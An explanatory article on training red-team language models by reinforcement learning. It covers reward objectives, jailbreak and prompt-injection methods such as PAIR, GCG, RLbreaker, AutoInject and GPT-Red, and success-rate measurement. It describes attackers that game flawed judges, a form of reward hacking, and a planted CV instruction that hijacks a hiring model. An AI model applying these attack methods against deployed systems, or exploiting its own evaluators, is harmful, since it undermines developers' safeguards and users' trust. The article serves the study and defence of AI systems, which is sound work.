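# Red-team language models trained by reinforcement learning

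## What a trained red-team model is

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system to find its failures before an outsider does. A language model is a program that writes text one short piece (a token) at a time. An attack on it is also text, in the form of a question, request or document that leads the model to break its developer's rules. People did this work by hand at first, and still do. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States produced 38,961 attacks in open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Such labor is slow and costly, and the failures it finds depend a good deal on who the workers are.

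A red-team language model writes test inputs in place of a human tester. Its developers start with an ordinary language model and train it by reinforcement learning, a method that makes outputs more probable when they receive a high numerical score, until it reliably writes inputs on which another model fails.

### The training loop

Training repeats a cycle. The attacker, the model being trained, receives an instruction and writes an attack. The instruction often names a goal, the specific failure to cause. The target, the model under attack, answers, and a judge scores the answer. The judge can be another language model with grading instructions, a smaller classifier, or a few lines of code that look for, say, a social security number in the reply. The training algorithm uses the score as a reward to adjust the attacker's weights, the numbers that determine which words it produces. This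 makes attacks with high scores more probable and attacks with low scores less so.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a current version. In each round, a goal generator proposes G goals, the attacker writes K candidate attacks for each, and the target and the scorer process all G × K attacks. With 50 goals and 8 attacks per goal, a round would have 400 episodes. One update then changes a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train, and the software merges the adapter into the attacker before the next round. The scorer can be replaced to suit the aim. This system uses a language model to grade policy violations, but a simple check for whether the target refused is enough when the aim is to provoke needless refusals.

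The attacker's developers need only send text and get a score back, without seeing inside the target. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which reports the founding experiment at DeepMind, deliberately assumed no access to the inner workings of either the target or the judge.

### The objective

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the attacker is a policy: a probability distribution over the texts it may write. Let z stand for the instruction, x for the attack, y for the target's answer and R(y) for the reward. The policy π(x | z) is then the probability that the attacker writes x when given z. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, state the usual objective as follows:

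maximize over π:  E[ R(y) − β · KL( π(· | z) ‖ π₀(· | z) ) ]

The expectation E is an average over the instructions drawn from a data set, the attacks sampled from the attacker and the answers sampled from the target. The reference model π₀ is commonly a frozen copy of the attacker from before training. The developers choose β, a positive number that sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

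That second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the attacker's distribution has moved from the reference, and it equals the average of log π(x | z) − log π₀(x | z) over attacks sampled from the attacker. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the attacker concentrates on texts that the reference would rarely produce. If training has made an attack 100 times as probable as it is under the reference, the difference for that attack is ln 100, about 4.6. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.46, nearly half the reward for a full success on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a program can compute the difference and apply the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the judge's score, by contrast, usually arrives once,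 at the end.

Hong and colleagues use the penalty despite this drawback to keep the attacks readable, since an attacker free to write anything may drift into gibberish. Perez and colleagues added it to keep their attacker from collapsing onto a single high-scoring question. In ordinary assistant training, the penalty also limits how far a model can exploit errors in its reward.

Some recent attackers are trained without the KL penalty. *Red-Bandit* (2025) omits it to save computation. *PISmith* (2026), a method for attacking defenses against prompt injection, gives a more principled reason, based on the identity KL = H(π, π₀) − H(π), where π is the attacker and π₀ is the reference model. The entropy H(π) measures how spread out the attacker's texts are, so penalizing KL encourages the variety that red teaming needs. But the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) keeps the attacker close to a general-purpose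 model with no particular skill at attacking. *PISmith* therefore keeps an entropy bonus and drops the cross-entropy term. This is reasonable, because an attacker's reference model is a weak attacker, whereas an assistant's is well behaved and worth staying close to. However, without the cross-entropy term, something else has to keep the attacks readable and prevent the attacker from exploiting the judge's mistakes.

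### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its policy forbids. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies jailbreaking, which aims to get around restrictions on a model's output, as a kind of direct prompting attack, meaning that the adversary is the user.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from a source with no authority to give them. The model's user may be entirely innocent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to rate job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the candidate, and the model complies. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as a single stream of tokens, and it has no built-in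 way to separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only assess. David C doubts that developers will ever fix this weakness completely.

The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful. These two rates can differ widely for the same attacker and target. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 10%, the ASR per attempt is 10%. If the attacker gets ten attempts at each goal, and a goal counts as reached when any of them works, the rate (written ASR@10) is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

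In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on which goals the testers sampled, what resources the attacker had, how the testers combined repeated attempts and what they counted as success. Two ASRs support a claim that one attacker is better than another only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the judges measure them accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues find that well-cited jailbreaking studies often fail one or both conditions.

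### Searching for a prompt and training an attacker

Automated attacks do not require training. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes two common methods that work without changing any model's weights. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an off-the-shelf language model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak, each time using its previous attempt, the target's reply and the judge's yes-or-no verdict. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) instead calculates which tokens to substitute, which requires access to the target's weights. It uses one backward pass through the target to find 256 promising substitutions at each position, tries a sample of 128 of them, and keeps the one that makes the target most likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

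Both methods search for one prompt at a time. *Red-Bandit* writes this task as p* = arg max r(T(p)), which means finding the prompt p that gets the highest-scoring response from target T. The search produces only that prompt, and each new goal requires a new search. Anything PAIR learns from fifty failed attempts at one goal is held in the running conversation and is lost when that conversation ends.

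Reinforcement learning optimizes the attacker's weights rather than an individual prompt. Each scored attack can shift the weights slightly, so the results of the search accumulate there. Training requires many calls to the target and judge, but afterwards a developer can produce a new attack by generating a few lines of text. The weights also store quirks of the target and judge used in training, including the judge's errors. Only a test on other goals and targets can distinguish general skill from habits that happened to score well in training.

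### The founding experiment

Perez and colleagues set an attacker against Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Gopher was trained on internet text, and only a hand-written prefix describing a respectful and polite assistant made it a chatbot. The attacker was also Gopher, and its task was to open a conversation with a single question that would draw an offensive reply.

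The team fine-tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher to judge replies, using the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) data set, a collection of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. The classifier gave the probability that a reply was offensive, and the team counted 0.5 or higher as a failure of the target model. It matched the labels in BAD 84.5% of the time, so every rate below is fairly rough. Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier can produce many false alarms, in which case people or other classifiers should check what it flags.

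The experiment compared four ways of producing questions. Zero-shot generation used only a prompt, and the other three each used results from an earlier method.

- Zero-shot generation used the untrained attacker with a one-line prompt announcing a list of questions to ask someone. The team sampled half a million distinct questions.
- Few-shot generation added five of those questions to the prompt as examples, chosen with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T was 0.1. A question with a score of 0.9 was thus about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one with a score of 0.1.
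- Supervised learning fine-tuned the attacker for one pass on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned attacker and continued with advantage actor-critic (A2C). This algorithm trains a second predictor alongside the attacker, which estimates at every token what reward the finished question will earn. Choices that lead to more reward than the estimate become more probable, and choices that lead to less become rarer.

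The reward rose with the classifier's probability of offense. The loss weighted the KL penalty by α and the A2C term by 1 − α, so the ratio α/(1 − α) corresponds roughly to β in the objective above. The team tried α values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, which give ratios of about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43.

The table gives the results for the 280-billion-parameter attacker, with the human-written questions from BAD for comparison. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the questions overlaps, so a higher figure means less variety. The last column is the share of three-word sequences that are unique.

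| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Offensive questions (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 2.3 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 7.1 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised | 8.7 | 9.0 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| RL, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| RL, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 19.5 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| RL, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 18.9 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
| Human (BAD) | 11.7 | 35.6 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

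The attacker was useful even before training. Only 3.7% of its half a million questions led to failures, but that came to 18,444 failures by the classifier's count. Reinforcement learning at the weakest penalty raised the rate to over 40%, though 78% of the questions at that setting contained the word "invisible". The attacker had settled on asking, in one phrasing or another, what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The zero-shot failures already include a question of this sort, in a group that invites the chatbot to imagine acting without consequences, so training reproduced at scale a weakness that plain sampling had exposed.

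At α = 0.4, the trained attacker drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human questions in BAD did, with nearly the same variety. But the comparison favored the attacker, which had trained on Gopher's replies for its whole run. The workers behind BAD had never seen a reply from Gopher and had written their questions for other chatbots, which Ganguli and colleagues put at 345 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The comparison also used only the opening questions of longer human conversations. The results are better evidence that the two approaches find different things than that the attacker outperforms people. More than a third of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most a fifth of the attacker's, and 37 of the 100 phrases most typical of the chatbot's offensive replies never occur in BAD.

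In the paper's appendix, a 7-billion-parameter attacker with no further training drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time when given few-shot examples picked almost entirely from the highest-scoring failures. That is about the rate of the large attacker trained by reinforcement learning at α = 0.4, and the Self-BLEU was only 33.7. However, 36% of the smaller attacker's questions were themselves offensive. Reinforcement learning clearly did better only in the two runs with weaker penalties, and the questions in those runs lost their variety. For the other harms in the paper, such as leaked training text and invented or misplaced phone numbers, Perez and colleagues used prompted attackers and judges as simple as a pattern match.

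The rates in the table are dated and don't show how often an attacker would succeed against a current model. A polite prefix is a weak defense, and a harmless-looking question often got past it. Developers have since trained targets specifically to withstand attacks. Attackers have also grown larger, and the largest later system is OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026).

The conflict between success and variety has persisted. The objective averages the reward over everything the attacker writes, so an attacker with one question that always works scores as well as an attacker with a thousand such questions. But a developer needs many different successful questions to repair the target. Raising the KL penalty restores some variety, but it also pulls the attacker toward a reference model that is poor at attacking, and Hong and colleagues found that success fell sharply as a result. At the end of 2024, *Diverse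 and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) still reported that earlier methods had typically achieved either diversity or effectiveness, and rarely both.

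## Choosing the target, the access and the attacker's moves

An attacker's success rate and the variety of its attacks depend partly on decisions its developers make before training. They choose the target, which failures to pursue, what the attacker can see and change, and which model it starts from. These choices also determine what a reported success rate means.

### The target

A target can be a bare model or a whole product, including its filters and tools. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a prompt-injection attacker called AutoInject on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which software agents handle emails, bank accounts and similar material containing planted instructions. AutoInject succeeded in 58% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 13% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was tested only on the banking tasks. But the team reached Claude through a service that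 added its own filter, and they think the filter explains much of the low rate. The 13% is therefore a result for a model plus a filter and can't be compared directly with the 58% for Gemini alone.

The attacker also has to be able to beat the target sometimes, because reinforcement learning works from differences in reward and an attacker that always fails produces none. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker directly against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and its success rate stayed at 0%. They recommend a low-compute test before each training run, in which the frozen attacker attempts the training tasks against the intended target, and going ahead only if some attacks succeed. If none do, they start with an easier target.

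### Any failure, or a given goal

Perez and colleagues trained an open-ended attacker, which earned a reward for any offensive reply. This approach suits a developer who wants to know what could go wrong in ordinary conversation, and it can find failures that nobody thought to list. However, the objective does not reward the attacker for covering many kinds of harm. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that even when the judge recognizes many kinds of harm, the attacker may learn to elicit only profanity. A high success rate would then not show whether the target is vulnerable to the other harms.

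Developers give a goal-conditioned attacker a specific failure to cause each time. In the system that Padmakumar and colleagues built at NVIDIA, the instruction combines a goal, such as getting the target to write malware, with either a concrete example of that goal or a way of disguising the request. Developers can then report a success rate for each goal and give the attacker goals that it didn't see in training. However, someone has to write the goals or generate them automatically, and the attacker won't look for failures outside the list.

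The judge must also check that the target did what the goal describes. In *When LLM Meets DRL*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) describe a target that was asked for help breaking into a government database and instead gave steps for attacking a sensor system. They count this as a failed attack, though an open-ended attacker would have earned a reward for it.

The goal can also come from an existing prompt. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker rewrites a seed prompt and earns part of its reward for preserving the seed's intent. Some seeds are harmless, and the attacker wins on those if the target refuses.

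An attacker that uses prompt injection against an agent needs a specific goal. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr observe that an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right parameters, such as an email to a particular address, so making the target generally compliant isn't enough. For chatbots, giving the attacker a goal is the better default when the developer must show which harms a test covered, and an open-ended run is a useful supplement.

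### What the attacker can see

Access to the target comes in several levels, and each adds information to the one before:

- The outcome alone: whether the agent carried out the planted instruction.
- The text of the target's reply.
- Token probabilities, which show how close the target came to writing something else.
- The full record of an agent's run, including its tool calls and intermediate steps.
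- The weights, from which an attacker can compute gradients, as GCG does.

A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights, but papers disagree about what else it can see. Chen, Nie and colleagues exclude token probabilities and call a rival method that needs them "gray-box". Yin and colleagues also exclude them. OpenAI describes GPT-Red's access as black-box, although GPT-Red often receives token log-likelihoods and sometimes the target's full run. Readers therefore need to check what each query returned and how many queries the attacker had.

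The term does not limit changes to the attacker itself. *Red-TTT* (2026) requires only sampling replies from the target, but it updates the attacker's weights during an attack.

Seeing the results of earlier attempts helps an attacker even without training. OpenAI gave a fixed, prompted attacker a tool for querying the target and compared it with the same attacker making independent attempts. With the same number of queries, the attacker that could revise its attempts succeeded more often, and its advantage was largest at high query counts.

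A developer testing its own model can grant any of this access. Generous access makes sense for finding and repairing failures, since a failure is worth fixing however the attacker found it. Estimating what outsiders could do requires limiting the attacker to the access they would have. AutoInject's reward, for example, can include whether the agent also finished the user's original task. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr acknowledge that this requires a stronger assumption about what the attacker can see than a reward based only on whether the injection worked. The assumption is realistic for a developer's stress test or for an attacker practicing on a private copy, but an outsider attacking a stranger's agent would rarely know whether the user's task was finished.

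### What counts as one move

In the most direct design, the attacker writes the attack itself, and each token is a move. The attacker can then write anything and fit it to the situation, but the number of possible texts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁵ possible 50-token texts.

RLbreaker, the system in *When LLM Meets DRL*, shrinks this space by having the policy choose rewriting operations. It splits a jailbreak into a harmful question, which stays fixed, and a structure around it, such as a fictional scene. An episode of training runs as follows:

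1. The system puts the question into a structure. A text encoder turns the resulting prompt into a vector of numbers, which is the state.
2. A small neural network reads the state and assigns probabilities to five operations: rephrase, shorten, expand, write something similar, or cross the structure with another one. The system samples one of them.
3. A helper model, GPT-3.5-turbo, carries out the operation, and the new prompt goes to the target.
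4. The encoder compares the target's reply u with a reference answer û, which a model without safety training wrote beforehand. The reward is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is close to 1 when the two texts have similar content.
5. The episode ends after five steps, or earlier if the reward passes a threshold of about 0.7.

Five operations over five steps give only 3,125 sequences, although the helper can carry out each operation in many ways.

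Chen, Nie and colleagues tested RLbreaker on questions from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. It succeeded on 100% of the test questions against Vicuna-7b and Mixtral-8x7B, 91% against Vicuna-13b, 74% against Llama-2-7b, 53% against Llama-2-70b and 37% against GPT-3.5-turbo. It beat all five rival methods on the open-weight targets and the three that could run on GPT-3.5-turbo; the other two need token probabilities or gradients. These rates reflect a long search in which the system tried another prompt structure whenever one failed, up to 200 for the Vicuna models and 1,000 for Llama-2-70b and GPT-3.5-turbo, within an overall cap of 10,000 queries. All six targets are now several generations old.

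Replacing the trained policy with random choices or a language model's choices lowered the success rate, so the policy had learned something useful about which operation to pick. The team also tried an attacker that wrote tokens, and it scored zero. This result is weak evidence about token-level attackers in general, because the attacker was GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, and could only append text to the harmful question. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about which reward it received.

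RLbreaker's policy does not take the target's reply as input, so the reply affects only the reward. A flat refusal and a reply that almost complies therefore lead to the same next state if the prompt is the same. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the operations and the reward but changes the policy's input. For each recent step, the system stores the prompt's vector, the operation, the reward and four features of the reply: whether it was a refusal, how predictable its wording was, its length and its toxicity.

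An attention mechanism then weighs these records by their relevance to the current prompt. Let φ(p) be the current prompt's vector, H the last K records (each of length d), and W_Q, W_K and W_V matrices learned in training. The state is φ(p) joined to a summary h:

α = softmax( W_Q φ(p) · (W_K H)ᵀ / √d ),  h = α W_V H

The weights α are positive and sum to 1, so h is a weighted average of the transformed records.

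Yoon and colleagues trained on 364 AdvBench requests and tested on the other 156, allowing 50 queries per request. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted only full compliance as success. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. PAIR is the prompted method from the previous section.

| Target | PAIR | RLbreaker | TrailBlazer |
|---|---|---|---|
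| Llama 3.2-11B | 75.6% (13.5) | 37.2% (21.4) | 95.5% (6.3) |
| Gemma 3-12B | 84.0% (10.4) | 98.7% (1.6) | 100% (3.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% (13.5) | 89.7% (6.8) | 96.8% (5.7) |
| GPT-oss-20B | 46.8% (17.8) | 4.5% (26.0) | 85.3% (21.8) |

The query counts leave out failed attacks, so a method that succeeds only on easy requests can look efficient. History helped most on GPT-oss-20B, where Yoon and colleagues think attackers without memory get stuck in repeated refusals. On Llama, remembering a single step raised the success rate from 37% to 65%, and remembering five raised it to 95.5%. The 95.5% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from five history lengths tried on the same test requests. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, TrailBlazer reached a 54% success rate against GPT-oss-20B without retraining, compared with 5% for RLbreaker.

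The policy can also choose a broader strategy and leave the writing to another model. Yoon and colleagues place RL-JACK, a 2024 system, in this group. Its actions are high-level instructions to a language model. Both designs produce fluent text and take little compute to train, because the network that learns is tiny. But the list of actions and the helper model's ability limit the attacks, and Yoon and colleagues name the five operations as a limitation of their own method. Having the policy write the whole text is better when the attack must fit a particular email or web page, provided the starting model is good enough to succeed sometimes.

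### The starting model

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write attacks. One remedy is a supervised warm start, in which the attacker first learns to imitate example attacks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) uses red-teaming conversations in its warm start, both to loosen the attacker's safety training and to teach the output format. A program relies on this format to find the attack in the model's output and send it to the target. The examples can also narrow the attacker's range of attacks early, as happened in the founding experiment.

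Another remedy is to start from a "helpful-only" model, one that hasn't been trained to refuse, as OpenAI did in some of its experiments. But Padmakumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which has had safety training, and reinforcement learning still made it a better attacker, including on goals it hadn't seen in training. Refusal therefore hinders training at the start but doesn't rule a model out. *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that a developer can start the attacker from the model it wants to defend, so it doesn't need a stronger outside model.

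Attackers have grown considerably since GPT-2, but their size has depended as much on the laboratory's budget as on the date, as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher shows. AutoInject has 1.5 billion parameters, while OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. Small attackers can also be effective. After training on a sequence of harder targets, Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter attacker reached 45% of its goals against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts.

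### Keeping attacks realistic

An attacker model with too much freedom finds failures that no outsider could cause. For example, if it could rewrite an agent's entire record, it could insert a fake order from the user. Developers therefore confine it to text that an outsider might control. AutoInject writes only a suffix to an instruction planted in untrusted content, such as the body of an email, and GPT-Red may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files. OpenAI can also require GPT-Red's text to fit the tool's format or a length limit, and it gives no reward for an invalid attack.

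Jailbreaks need different limits. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, because the reply would give the user nothing new. It also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

An injection can also be judged by whether the agent still completes the user's own task, since a user may notice when it fails. Rewarding the attacker for this can have odd effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 75% of the banking tasks without an attack and 98.5% under AutoInject's attacks, so the planted text apparently helped the agent with the user's tasks.

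### When prompting is enough

A strong model with good instructions often makes training unnecessary. PAIR beat the trained RLbreaker on two of the four targets in the table. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, AutoInject succeeded 88% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano, an easy target, without weight updates. Training raised this only to 98%. Against the harder GPT-5-nano, training raised the success rate from 19% to 37%.

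OpenAI found the same pattern with a much larger attacker. Prompted GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers on a set of injection scenarios, even without querying the target. On ten data-theft tasks, it did about as well as GPT-Red at first, but it stopped making progress on the harder tasks while GPT-Red continued to find successful attacks.

It makes sense to run a prompted attacker first. If it breaks the target often and in different ways, that is enough for an audit. If it succeeds only occasionally, training has some successes to reinforce. Training is also worthwhile when the developer needs many successful attacks to repair the target. Collecting 10,000 of them takes about a million attempts at a 1% success rate, but 25,000 at 40%, plus the queries used in training.

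## Building the reward and catching false successes

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to increase whatever the reward measures. If the judge mistakes some kind of harmless reply for a failure by the target model, the attacker learns to elicit more of those replies, and its measured success rate rises. Developers therefore have to decide where the score comes from and how to detect when it is wrong.

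### Where the score comes from

The simplest source of reward is a fixed harm classifier, a model already trained on labeled examples to tell harmful text from harmless text. Llama Guard and WildGuard are two open classifiers. A classifier returns a probability of harm for each reply, needs no new instructions for each goal and costs little to run. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used a similar judge, Jev, to make chat models safer. Jev is a commercial model that returns only the probability of a yes-or-no answer, and the judge calls for a run with 76,800 replies cost about $2.

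A fixed classifier is weak on harms that its training data covers poorly. Padmakumar and colleagues note that most content-safety data sets contain few or no examples of malware or data theft, so classifiers trained on them will probably judge those harms poorly. Such a classifier suits an open-ended search for harms that its training data covers well, such as insults and threats.

A prompted judge, a language model with grading instructions, needs only a description of the goal, so it can cover goals that have no classifier. In Padmakumar and colleagues' system, a large model turns each goal into five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply, where "yes" means the target did what the attacker wanted. A smaller model then answers them. The team tried both an 8-billion-parameter model and the target itself as the judge, and the target generally worked better.

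A judge with a graded rubric can reward partial success, which helps when full successes are rare. One such rubric is the five-point scale that human labelers used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges: refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. But a graded rubric also requires the judge to draw finer distinctions, and the attacker can learn to elicit replies that sound compliant but contain nothing useful. Prompted judges suit goals that a developer can describe but can't reduce to a rule.

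When the failure is an action, a program can check for it. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to talk a larger agent into misusing its tools. Slingshot can only send messages. A program rewards it if the agent makes the forbidden tool calls with the right arguments or leaks a specified piece of data. This check requires a test environment that records what the agent does, and it suits agents much better than chatbots.

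A program that assigns rewards can only judge success as accurately as its rule allows. Padmakumar and colleagues first trained attackers on single goals with detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. The malware detector only checked whether the reply contained code, since no simple program can decide whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which usually produced some code and earned the reward. The detector also missed some code, including PowerShell programs. The rule must also match the goal description. Some goals scored zero because the generated instructions no longer matched what the detector checked for.

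Even a rule that judges success correctly can reward the wrong skill. An agent may fail at a task because it misunderstands the request, and an attacker trained on such tasks learns to give clearer instructions. Nellessen and Kachman therefore recommend keeping only tasks that the agent can do but refuses to do.

The reward can also be the likelihood of a chosen answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, give their attacker a harmful answer y* and have it write a question x and an opening s for the reply. The reward is

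r = log p(y* | x, s)

where p is the probability that the target assigns to y*. No judge is involved, but the developer needs the target's token probabilities. The advantage is a signal long before the first success. If an attack raises the probability of y* from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the target will still practically never write it, but the reward has risen by ln 1,000, about 6.9.

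This reward gives little credit for an equally harmful answer in different words. It can also give high reward when the target does little harm. In Du and colleagues' main illustration, the chosen answer is only an agreeable first line, so a target that gives it a high likelihood may start to comply but not finish. The measured success rate also depends heavily on the final judge. After training against Llama-2-7b, their attacker succeeded against GPT-4o in 41.4% of single attempts by keyword matching, but in 25.0% according to a prompted GPT-4o judge. Against GPT-4o mini, the rates were 39.4% and 13.5%. A likelihood reward is most useful for training against an open-weight target that resists almost every attack, or for checking whether a model can produce one particular answer. Another judge should then confirm the successes.

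### The shape of the reward

Developers can use a judge's probability r directly as the reward, round it to 0 or 1, or transform it. For example, −log(1 − r) gives much more weight to scores near 1. As r goes from 0.5 to 0.99, the plain reward doesn't quite double, while the transformed reward rises almost sevenfold, from 0.69 to 4.61. Raising r from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much to the transformed reward as raising it from 0 to 0.5.

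Averaging log-transformed scores instead of raw scores can change which attack ranks higher. Suppose attack A always scores 0.7, while attack B scores 0.99 half the time and 0.2 otherwise. A has the higher raw average, 0.70 to about 0.60, but B has the higher transformed average, 2.41 to 1.20. The logarithm thus favors attacks that sometimes cause a blatant failure over attacks that reliably cause a doubtful one, which is often what a red team wants.

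The transformed reward is also more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Lee and colleagues measured the typical gap between a judge's stated probability and how often it was right on harmful test items. The gap was about 0.014 for Jev and 0.05 for both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The difference between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 is smaller than any of these gaps, so the attacker may be optimizing for noise. The reward also becomes infinite at r = 1 and needs a cap. The plain probability is a safer default unless the developer has checked the judge's high scores.

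Rounding a judge's verdicts to 0 or 1 discards information. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in groups of eight replies to the same prompt, and the model learned nothing from a group if all eight earned the same reward. This happened in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts when Jev's verdicts were rounded, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the probability. The team also used a separate judge to count harmful replies that Jev confidently passed as safe. As a share of all replies to harmful prompts, these rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs with rounding, but fell in all 11 runs with the probability as the reward. These experiments trained targets, and nobody has shown the same effect for attackers, but the loss of signal should carry over because it depends only on tied rewards within a group.

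Small differences between the lowest rewards can matter too. Padmakumar and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one and −0.2 for output from which the program couldn't extract an attack. In their system with many goals, this worked better than the other schemes they tried. In the single-goal experiments, raising both lower rewards by 0.2 made little difference.

### Combining several terms

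A reward often has to measure more than an attack's success, such as its novelty and whether its length is reasonable. Averaging the terms lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. Multiplying them limits this, because a score near zero on any term pulls the whole reward toward zero.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Length | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known trick | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
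| Partly works, fairly new | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The mean gives the repeated trick a slightly higher score, while the product gives the newer attack almost five times the score of the repeated trick. With a sum or mean, the attacker can also ignore whichever term is hardest to increase. Beutel and colleagues generated a separate reward for each goal and found that their attacker neglected the hardest term.

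Multiplication has its own cost, because one term near zero wipes out the signal from all the others. If success is almost always zero, a product teaches the attacker nothing about novelty or length. Slingshot's reward combines the two methods:

R = (S + C) × Q × F × G

S is 1 if the program confirms success and 0 otherwise. C is a prompted judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how coherent the attack's strategy is. Q drops from 1 to 0.4 if the agent ends the conversation as suspicious, F drops to 0.5 if the judge finds a refusal, and G falls as low as 0.1 for gibberish. Adding C gives the attacker a reward to learn from before its first success. When Nellessen and Kachman removed it, the success rate on the hardest held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%.

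The formula can rank a failure above a success. A coherent attack that fails without a refusal earns 0.8 if C is 0.8, while a successful attack with C at 0.4 earns only 0.7 if the agent refused before giving in. So the judge influences training even though a program decides what counts as success. Working through a few such cases by hand before a run is an easy way to find unintended rankings.

### A classifier made from the target's own outputs

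In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected to starting with a ready-made classifier. They argued that if a classifier can already recognize the failures, a developer could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, and red teaming would add little. A classifier made for other text may also define failure in a way that doesn't fit the target model. The filtering argument is weaker for developers who want to repair the model rather than block its output, but a poorly fitting classifier is still a problem for them.

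Their main experiment looked for false statements from GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) and had three steps.

1. Explore. The team prompted GPT-3 for interesting facts and filtered out text that didn't look like factual claims. They then grouped the statements by similarity and sampled evenly from the groups, so that the sample covered the range of what the model wrote.
2. Establish. Contractors labeled 20,000 statements, with two people reading each one. The labels were true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, and neither. The team added "neither" after seeing how many of GPT-3's statements were opinions, vague or obscure. They trained five classifiers on the labels and used them together.
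3. Exploit. They trained GPT-2-large by reinforcement learning to write prompts, with a reward for completions that the classifiers confidently called false and a second term for variety.

For comparison, they trained another attacker with classifiers based on CREAK, an existing set of about 11,500 claims labeled only true or false. The CREAK classifiers labeled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, while the human labelers marked 22% false. The classifiers also labeled 95% of the completions elicited by the attacker false, but those completions showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were toxic or described violent events and made no claim that could be true or false. The classifiers had only two labels, so they had to label this material true or false, and the attacker exploited the resulting errors.

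With the classifiers built from GPT-3's statements, the share of completions rated false rose from 30% to 74%. This was a clear improvement on the CREAK run, but the same classifiers supplied both the reward and the 74% figure. The attacker wrote mostly about American politics, and the completions resembled political misinformation, yet almost none of the false statements in the classifiers' training data were political. Casper and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had generalized to a new subject. The attacker may also have moved to a subject on which nobody had tested the classifiers, and a human check of the final completions would have helped to show whether their ratings were accurate.

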